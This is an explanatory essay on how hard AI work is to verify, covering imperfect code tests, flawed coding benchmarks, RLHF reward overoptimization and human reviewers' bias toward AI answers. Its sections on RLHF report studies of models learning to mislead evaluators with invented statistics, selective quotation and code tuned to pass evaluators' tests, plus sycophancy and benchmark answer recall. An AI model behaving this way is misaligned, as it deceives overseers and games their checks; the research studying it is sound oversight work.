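In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five conditions that make some tasks much easier to check than others: people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the check closely tracks true quality, and answers can be ranked, not just passed or failed. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

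The conditions give very different results for four tasks:

| Condition | Sudoku | Proof in Lean | Essay | Plan to keep an AI system safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes | Yes, once people agree on the statement | On facts, but less on quality | On the aim, but often not on what achieves it |
| Speed | Seconds | Seconds to hours | Minutes to read, hours to check the facts | Possibly years |
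| Many at once | Yes | Yes, with enough computers | Only with many readers | Rarely |
| Close match to true quality | Exact | Nearly exact | Loose | Unknown until something goes wrong |
| Ranking of answers | Little need | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes, but readers differ | Rough |

Lean fails the last condition because it doesn't rank answers, and it sometimes fails the speed condition. Xena reports that compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory and succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores. Neither failure matters much for oversight. Wei chose the conditions to predict what AI can learn. A ranking helps a model improve step by step, but an overseer who only has to accept or reject an answer doesn't need one. For the overseer, a close match with true quality matters most, because speed doesn't help if the check accepts bad answers.

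Wei points out that an essay can take longer to check than to write. A single sentence may contain a claim that takes an hour to trace. A safety plan is more like a new diet, another of Wei's examples. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A plan for a dangerous AI system is harder still to check, because a failed trial might do serious harm, and a year without an accident may only mean that nothing tested the plan.

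Wei notes that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for an exam. Bloom's 68 Lean statements made solutions to Erdős problems easier to check. Engineers can do the same for parts of a safety plan, such as by testing whether a shutdown command stops every copy of a model within a minute. But somebody still has to decide whether a system that passes all such tests is safe, and no one has written that claim in a form a computer can check.

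## Code that passes its tests: many samples and an imperfect check

Software is harder to check reliably than a Lean proof but easier than an essay. Programmers write unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A computer can often run hundreds of these tests in seconds. But they cover only the inputs somebody thought of, so code that passes may be wrong on others. Correct code may also fail if it works in a way the tests' author didn't expect.

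### Drawing hundreds of programs

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, at a time when one was usual. Its main coding test was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues reported in open-source projects. For each issue, the model has to edit the project's code so that the issue's tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated sampling also saved money, since five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

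The mathematics problems had no tests, so Brown and colleagues tried selecting the most common answer, the answer a reward model scored highest, or the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. As the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, which is all but two of the 128 problems. The selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. Most of the newly solved problems had right answers in very few samples, and a vote usually misses those because some wrong answer is more common.

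This contrast makes selection in coding look better than it is. The 56% figure includes any issue for which at least one sample passes the tests, even if that sample is wrong. The tests also came from the developers who fixed the issue, so someone with an unfixed bug doesn't have them yet.

Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on another. Repeated sampling makes this worse, because if each of 20 programs has a one in ten chance of passing by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. The overall results were much the same without those problems, so flakiness doesn't explain the rise to 56%.

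### Why a weak model can't catch up

The acceptance formula implies that drawing more samples for a task doesn't make an accepted program more likely to be right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) applied this to comparisons between models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first circulated as "Inference Scaling fLaws". If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, no number of samples will let the weak model match it.

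They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises for which other researchers had written many extra tests. They used the original tests to select programs and the extra tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. One exercise is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off their decimals passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

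The paper's figures for Llama 3.1 8B make a good worked example. About 58% of the HumanEval exercises are easy for it, with an average success rate of 87%, and the other 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The original tests accept all correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. On a hard exercise,

share of accepted programs that are correct = 0.13 × 1 / (0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 0.25) ≈ 37%

On an easy one the share is 96%. If the model keeps trying until something passes, it ends up with a correct program on about 72% of all exercises, so a model that gets 75% right at the first attempt is out of its reach. The same figures show how the results change along the way:

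| Attempts allowed | Correct program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

The third attempt adds more wrong programs than correct ones to the accepted set. Most easy exercises yield a passing program on the first attempt, so 83% of the exercises left after one attempt are hard, and on those, more wrong programs than correct ones pass the tests.

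The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does, even if computing is free. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best in this example to stop after two attempts. If it does more than about five times as much harm, as a security hole might, the model isn't worth using at all. In the paper's measurements, when a wrong program was counted as doing four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models shown.

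The tests set this ceiling, and better tests would raise it. If the tests accepted only 1% of wrong programs, 94% of the programs accepted on hard exercises would be correct. Stroebl and colleagues say that poor tests on a subset of the exercises largely drive their result, but that subset is big. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. The models and exercises are old, but the argument applies to any model and any check that sometimes accepts bad work.

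### Adding a second weak check

Several poor checks can together be as effective as one good one if their errors are independent. In the example, if a second set of tests also accepted a quarter of wrong programs, but independently of the first, only one wrong program in 16 would pass both. The share of correct programs among those accepted on hard exercises would rise from 37% to 71%, and a third independent set would bring it to about 91%. If all three sets missed the same wrong programs, the share would stay at 37%.

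AI judges are often closer to the second case. In Iyengar's tests, majority votes among judges and the Weaver scoring system each helped on one benchmark but not on the other. The gain seems to depend on whether the judges have different blind spots, which is hard to know without a set of correctly graded answers. For code, a more promising option is to combine different kinds of checks, such as running a program and having a second model read it.

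### What maintainers thought of code that passed

Most open-source projects have maintainers, experienced developers who decide which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) to merge into the official code. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to judge AI-written PRs. The PRs were meant to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from the original SWE-bench that engineers had screened for unfair tests.

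Maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told who or what had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided the models' results by 0.68, so that a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

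After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. Without the adjustment, the published figures imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the changes that passed. Some rejections were for style or ignoring the project's conventions, but others were because the change broke other code or didn't fix the issue.

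The 68% is based on 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's intervals leave out. The adjusted share of passing changes that maintainers would reject could therefore be anywhere from about a third to just over half. Even a third is far too high for anyone who wants to merge every change that passes.

METR lists several other limits. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and most of the issues needed only small fixes. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better. However, the maintainers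 were told to ignore missing tests, which made the comparison easier for the AI.

The share of unacceptable changes that pass the tests is more useful for judging selection. If every change that failed the tests was also unacceptable, as METR assumes, then between 36% and 44% of the changes that maintainers would have rejected passed the tests, depending on whether one makes the adjustment. If a model writes an acceptable change for an issue one time in ten, and 40% of its unacceptable changes pass the tests, only about 22% of its passing changes would be acceptable. Drawing 250 samples wouldn't raise that percentage.

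### Tests that reject correct code

METR also showed maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected acceptable work. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published about two weeks earlier, reported serious faults in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited. These were problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

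About 35% of the audited problems had tests that required one particular implementation. For example, one issue in the project pylint was a request to show type information in diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Another 19% had tests for features that the description left out. One problem in the mathematics library SymPy described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

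The two results can be reconciled. OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether a test had rejected one in a particular case. These can differ because a model can fail an unfair test with code that is wrong anyway. METR's one issue in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. OpenAI's 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because it audited only problems that were difficult for a strong model. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of the full 500.

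If no model could pass those problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But models were passing some of them, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from Django's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI probed models from three companies, one from each, and all of them could reproduce details of some original fixes or problem texts. Tests that require a name nobody could guess favour models that have already seen the answer, which largely defeats the benchmark's purpose.

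Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less of a problem than false acceptances, because one can draw another sample. That is true of Lean, which accepts almost nothing wrong. With ordinary tests, rejecting a correct program means drawing again, and the next program may be a wrong one that passes. If the tests in the earlier example rejected half of the correct programs and still accepted a quarter of the wrong ones, the share of correct programs among those accepted on hard exercises would fall from 37% to 23%.

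After OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, it audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. This time, some tests rejected correct solutions and others were too limited to catch incomplete ones. Human reviewers found the second fault in 9.4% of the tasks, about twice as many as AI agents had found. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten of those 80 points came from broken tasks.

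In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every coding leaderboard should have an audit trail, including a list of the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on a cleaner subset. This seems modest, since both audits found faults in benchmarks that companies had been using to announce new models.

### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' judgment into the check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and specified what a change would need before they would merge it. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The other criteria affect the scores of solutions that pass all the blockers.

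Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and several other checks cover what those tests miss:

- The grader runs the model's own tests on the original, unrepaired code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there can't have detected the bug.
- Limits on which files a solution may touch, and on how much it may change, catch unnecessary rewriting.
- A language model adapts the tests to a solution's choice of names, so that a correct solution doesn't fail as it would have in the pylint example.
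- A language model also reads the code and grades it for things like readability and fit with the project's conventions.

Each task's author also tried to write a deliberately bad solution that would pass the criteria and a good solution that the criteria would wrongly reject. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives. If the figure refers to false positives alone, it would reduce a false positive rate of 10% to about 2%, which is a large gain for selection.

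One of their examples shows a problem that a maintainer thinking about future changes can see but a test of current behaviour can't. A C++ project needed all of its warnings to go through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and the rest straight to the place where the function currently prints. The program's output was right, but if somebody later changed where warnings go, only the first line of each of these warnings would move. Whether this should block a merge is a matter of taste, and another maintainer might have accepted it with a comment.

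Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps most of this method and makes the tasks larger. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and there are 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For instance, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both without being told.

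| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 49.1% for the model. A model's share of mergeable solutions is at least as high as its score, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points. Cognition shows each model at its best-scoring reasoning setting, which slightly favours models with lucky runs, so the gap of under three points between the top two is weak evidence that the leader is better.

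The maintainers wrote the criteria but don't read the models' solutions, so FrontierCode's results are predictions of their verdicts. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning the answers, which also makes it harder for outsiders to audit the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Outside Cognition, Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* runs its own implementation of 132 tasks, with three attempts at each.

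A benchmark that will grade dozens of models can justify 40 hours of work on each task. Hardly anyone would spend that long on the criteria for one bug fix, so in everyday work somebody still has to read the code that passes. Maintainers make mistakes too. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change in the original project, partly because reviewers kept finding cases that the original had missed. In one task, an AI agent checking the benchmark found a security vulnerability in the project's code.

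## Training on human approval: when answers learn to look right

When a weak test accepts a wrong program, the model that wrote it doesn't change, so its next program is no more likely to fool the test. If developers train the model on the test's verdicts, its later programs can become more likely to fool it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices among its answers, so the model can learn to exploit any mistake that people make regularly.

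### From choices to a training signal

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a few steps, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) lists similar steps for its own model. First, the model writes several answers to the same request, and paid raters judge how good each one is. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they run the main model on many requests and repeatedly adjust it so that answers with high predicted ratings become more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step because the step requires far more judgments than developers could afford to pay people for.

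The reward model gives each answer a single number. Developers usually assume that the gap between two scores determines how often a rater will prefer one answer to the other, a rule called the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A reward model predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring of two answers 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 73% of the time, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the wrong answer one point higher, and the main model will then write more answers like it.

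People do prefer good answers on most everyday requests, and RLHF makes models much more usable. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model without such training. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then rambled about the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. But training also changes features of answers that have little to do with quality. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that reward was strongly correlated with length and that training consistently made answers longer.

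### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch, using small models with about 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it in separate runs with two different reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena.

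For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was a fairly realistic substitute for human judgment. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and their verdicts correlated more strongly with this reward (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49).

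People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs of their choice. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
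|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares mistakes on the same questions.

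With the task-specific reward, evaluators' error rate ended up above 50%, which is worse than chance. Since about half of the answers were correct, this means people approved wrong answers more often than right ones, so their approval had become weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

The programmers' approval was still evidence that a program was correct, but weaker evidence than before. Suppose 35% of programs are correct and the programmers accept 65% of the correct ones. If their false positive rate rises from 29.6% to 47.9%, the share of accepted programs that are correct falls from 54% to 42%, even though the model is right just as often.

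Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise in errors. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people didn't cause it either. With only ten programmers, though, the programmers' result barely reaches the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049).

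### How wrong answers got past people

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. The earlier ones had sometimes been irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also quoted real fragments of a passage selectively, which could mislead even someone who checked the quotations. Before training, an argument sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, so evaluators could no longer rely on this clue.

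Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while those from the original model typically failed the first. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program fooled the evaluator. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own simple tests, which the training had prepared the model to pass.

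As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead. Correctness then rose, and the false positive rate went up much less. This suggests that the main cause was the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work. The probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

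### The dispute over the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue that bugs may explain much of the effect. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that nearly nine in ten of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. A model trained this way can mostly only guess the answer, and can improve only how persuasive it sounds. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions.

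They then repeated the general-reward run with a newer model, complete stories and an instruction to reason before answering. Correctness rose from about 50% to over 70%. In a further run, they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes. The model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the critique claims at one point that it is. The older model or the original instructions must have contributed too.

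Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because hurried people can't check a long article either, and that many training set-ups cut long texts short. The first point is reasonable if the set-up is meant to model hurried supervision. But the original paper called its set-up standard and didn't mention that the reward model was never given the story. Hurried supervision also doesn't explain why the model being trained was given only a tenth of it.

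Nobody disputes that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but the critique weakens the case for expecting an effect this large from ordinary, well-run RLHF. In the reading runs, the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Competent developers would avoid that on a reading test, but they may not be able to on problems that neither they nor the model can solve.

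The criticism weakens the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics doubt this explains most of the effect. They did not repeat the programming runs or any of the human evaluations.

### Flattery learned from ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on human feedback rewards misleading people, and note that this has already happened in released products. The best-documented form is sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of comparisons Anthropic collected for RLHF. Raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising a model for higher predicted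 ratings sometimes made it less truthful.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Later studies found that some models sided with whichever party to a moral conflict was telling the story, and that some complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. The 100% figure is a maximum, so we can infer little from it about a typical model or request.

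According to Chandna and colleagues, the failures in products came from training on feedback from users rather than from paid annotators. The difference probably matters, because an annotator usually follows written instructions to judge an answer to somebody else's question, while a user may be judging praise of their own business plan. Wen and colleagues are also wary of public votes such as those on Chatbot Arena, because the voters are often anonymous, untrained people who spend perhaps a minute on each comparison. Companies use such votes to train their models and to advertise them, so a model's ratings may improve partly because it has become better at pleasing voters.

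### Picking from a few answers changes little

Someone who picks the best of 16 drafts relies on the same fallible judgment as RLHF does, but much less heavily. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far selection or training has shifted a model's outputs. They take outputs from the new process, calculate how many times more likely each one is than under the original model, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is in nats, where one nat corresponds to a factor of e, or about 2.72.

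For best-of-n, the calculation is short if no two outputs tie. Let u be the share of the original model's outputs that score below a given output. In a single draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of n draws has the density n·u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1)·log u. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

divergence of best-of-n = log n − (n − 1)/n

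This is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64, or typical factors of about 6 and 24. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper limit, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model can give just two answers, each half of the time, even a million draws can't move it more than 0.69 nats, because selection can at most pick the better answer every time. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice.

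A small divergence also limits how much good selection can improve answers. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if quality is normally distributed, a divergence of K nats from the original model can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For the best of 100 samples, that limit is about 2.7. A perfect selector gets 2.5, so best-of-n can achieve most of the improvement its small divergence allows.

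Best-of-n can't make any particular output more than n times as likely, because the output still has to appear among the n draws. For oversight, this limit is its most reassuring property. If a model writes a certain skillfully misleading answer once in a million tries, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million, however highly the selector rates it. Training has no such limit and could make the model give that answer every time. That would be a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the original model, and best-of-n would need nearly three million draws to diverge that far.

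### When a higher score means a worse answer

How far can developers push a model towards a flawed score before the answers get worse? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for huge numbers of human ratings. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters and called its scores the true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and used these proxies to select or train answers from another model. As they pushed harder, true quality first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fit the gain in true quality:

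- best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

Here α describes how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly its flaws take over. Both depend on the proxy, and the two methods have different values. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives the following results:

| Samples | Divergence (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
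| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 samples, and 16 samples already achieve 90% of that. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the divergence of the peak, compared with about 7.4 times under the formula for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improves and then degrades answers more slowly per nat of divergence, but it uses far more nats.

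Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted to all the results at once. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A common safeguard is to penalise the model during training for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier.

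If the proxies' errors had been independent and normally distributed, like those in the optimizer's curse example, they would have reduced the gain but not reversed it. The fall therefore shows that the errors were of a more harmful kind, such as very large errors on unusual answers.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the raters. To see how much more data would help, they varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M). Under the simplest version of this law, increasing the gain by 41% would require squaring the number of comparisons, from 300,000 to 90 billion. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several runs, and under that law squaring the number of comparisons would double the gain. Under either law, developers can't count on more ratings of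 the same kind to make a proxy safe under much stronger optimisation.

Other researchers have tried to prevent the decline by changing how the selector uses the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers an answer's score when the answer is unlike those the reward model was trained on. In its experiments, the performance of standard best-of-n still rose and then fell as n grew, while the cautious version kept improving. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the decline is inevitable and gives a method for choosing how hard to select.

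These remedies address the gap between the reward model and the raters, but not the raters' mistakes. Gao and colleagues could see quality fall because their stand-in for the raters judged every answer by the same standard, whatever the proxy's score. If people are the final judges and the model has learned to exploit their weaknesses, approval may keep rising while the answers get no better, as happened in Wen's experiment.

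### AI help for the evaluator

Better evaluators would address this more directly. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique code. It caught substantially more deliberately inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

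CriticGPT was itself trained with RLHF, so it could have learned to write critiques that merely sound convincing. The researchers reduced this danger by having contractors insert most of the bugs and record them. The same contractors then rated the critiques, so they knew at least one fault that a good critique had to mention. This makes critiques much easier to judge, but it doesn't help with faults that nobody knows about.

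The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had marked as flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they substantially lowered the rating because of a fault CriticGPT had found. A second rater without critiques lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of answers marked flawless. This comparison overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, while the 6% appears to cover answers marked flawless in general. If CriticGPT flagged half of them, it would have found serious faults in 12% of the total, still twice the rate without critiques.

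CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques included more real bugs and more nonexistent ones. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. But McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether such help leads to better models.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the human raters. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

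They then tried nine kinds of AI assistance on the 280 hard sentences. Showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. None of the other kinds produced a clear improvement. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the verdict was right but worse where it was wrong.

The combined system reached 91.3% when raters had help from the quotations. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because many raters had done the task before. In a later round, raters with more experience and no help brought the combined system to 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

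Somebody also has to catch an AI assistant's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, after the researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts objected to only 44% of the planted errors, and to 10% of the correct assessments.

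## Reviewers who expect the AI to be right: experiments on bias

Even experts miss an AI's errors, perhaps because reviewers usually expect an AI to be right. They are often right to expect this, since few people would use a model that was wrong most of the time, but it can lead them to accept its mistakes too. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, which may include the belief that a model is reliable.

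In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with reviewers who knew that a model was usually but not always right. They compared the reviewers' accuracy with the accuracy of accepting all the model's answers.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

For Study 1, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had tested the model, GPT-3.5, beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model for about seven minutes, and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

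Talking to GPT-3.5 raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%. They would have reached 75% by accepting its original answers, and the gap between 71% and 75% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

When GPT-3.5 had been wrong, participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of 192 cases. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies the following results:

| | GPT-3.5 right (576 answers) | GPT-3.5 wrong (192 answers) | All answers |
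|---|---|---|---|
| Participants after the conversation | about 82% | about 38% | 71% |
| Accepting every answer | 100% | 0% | 75% |

Participants corrected more than a third of the model's mistakes but gave wrong answers to nearly a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly. The model had given three times as many correct answers as wrong ones, so these errors lowered overall accuracy by about 13 points, while the corrections raised it by only about nine.

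Even 38% overstates how well people detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had been wrong beforehand but gave the right answer in the conversation. Four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and six had learned nothing useful. Participants drew out a contradiction or worked out the answer from what the model told them in only 40 cases, or 21% of the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose false claims were consistent with one another.

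Reading arguments for both answers made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. But people who had read them were right more often when GPT-3.5 was wrong. They also moved less towards its answers, raising the odds they gave those answers about threefold on average, compared with about fivefold in the other group. The accuracy result for wrong answers is the study's most encouraging for oversight, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it should be repeated. The arguments also made people less confident in answers that were mostly right, which made their probability estimates less accurate overall.

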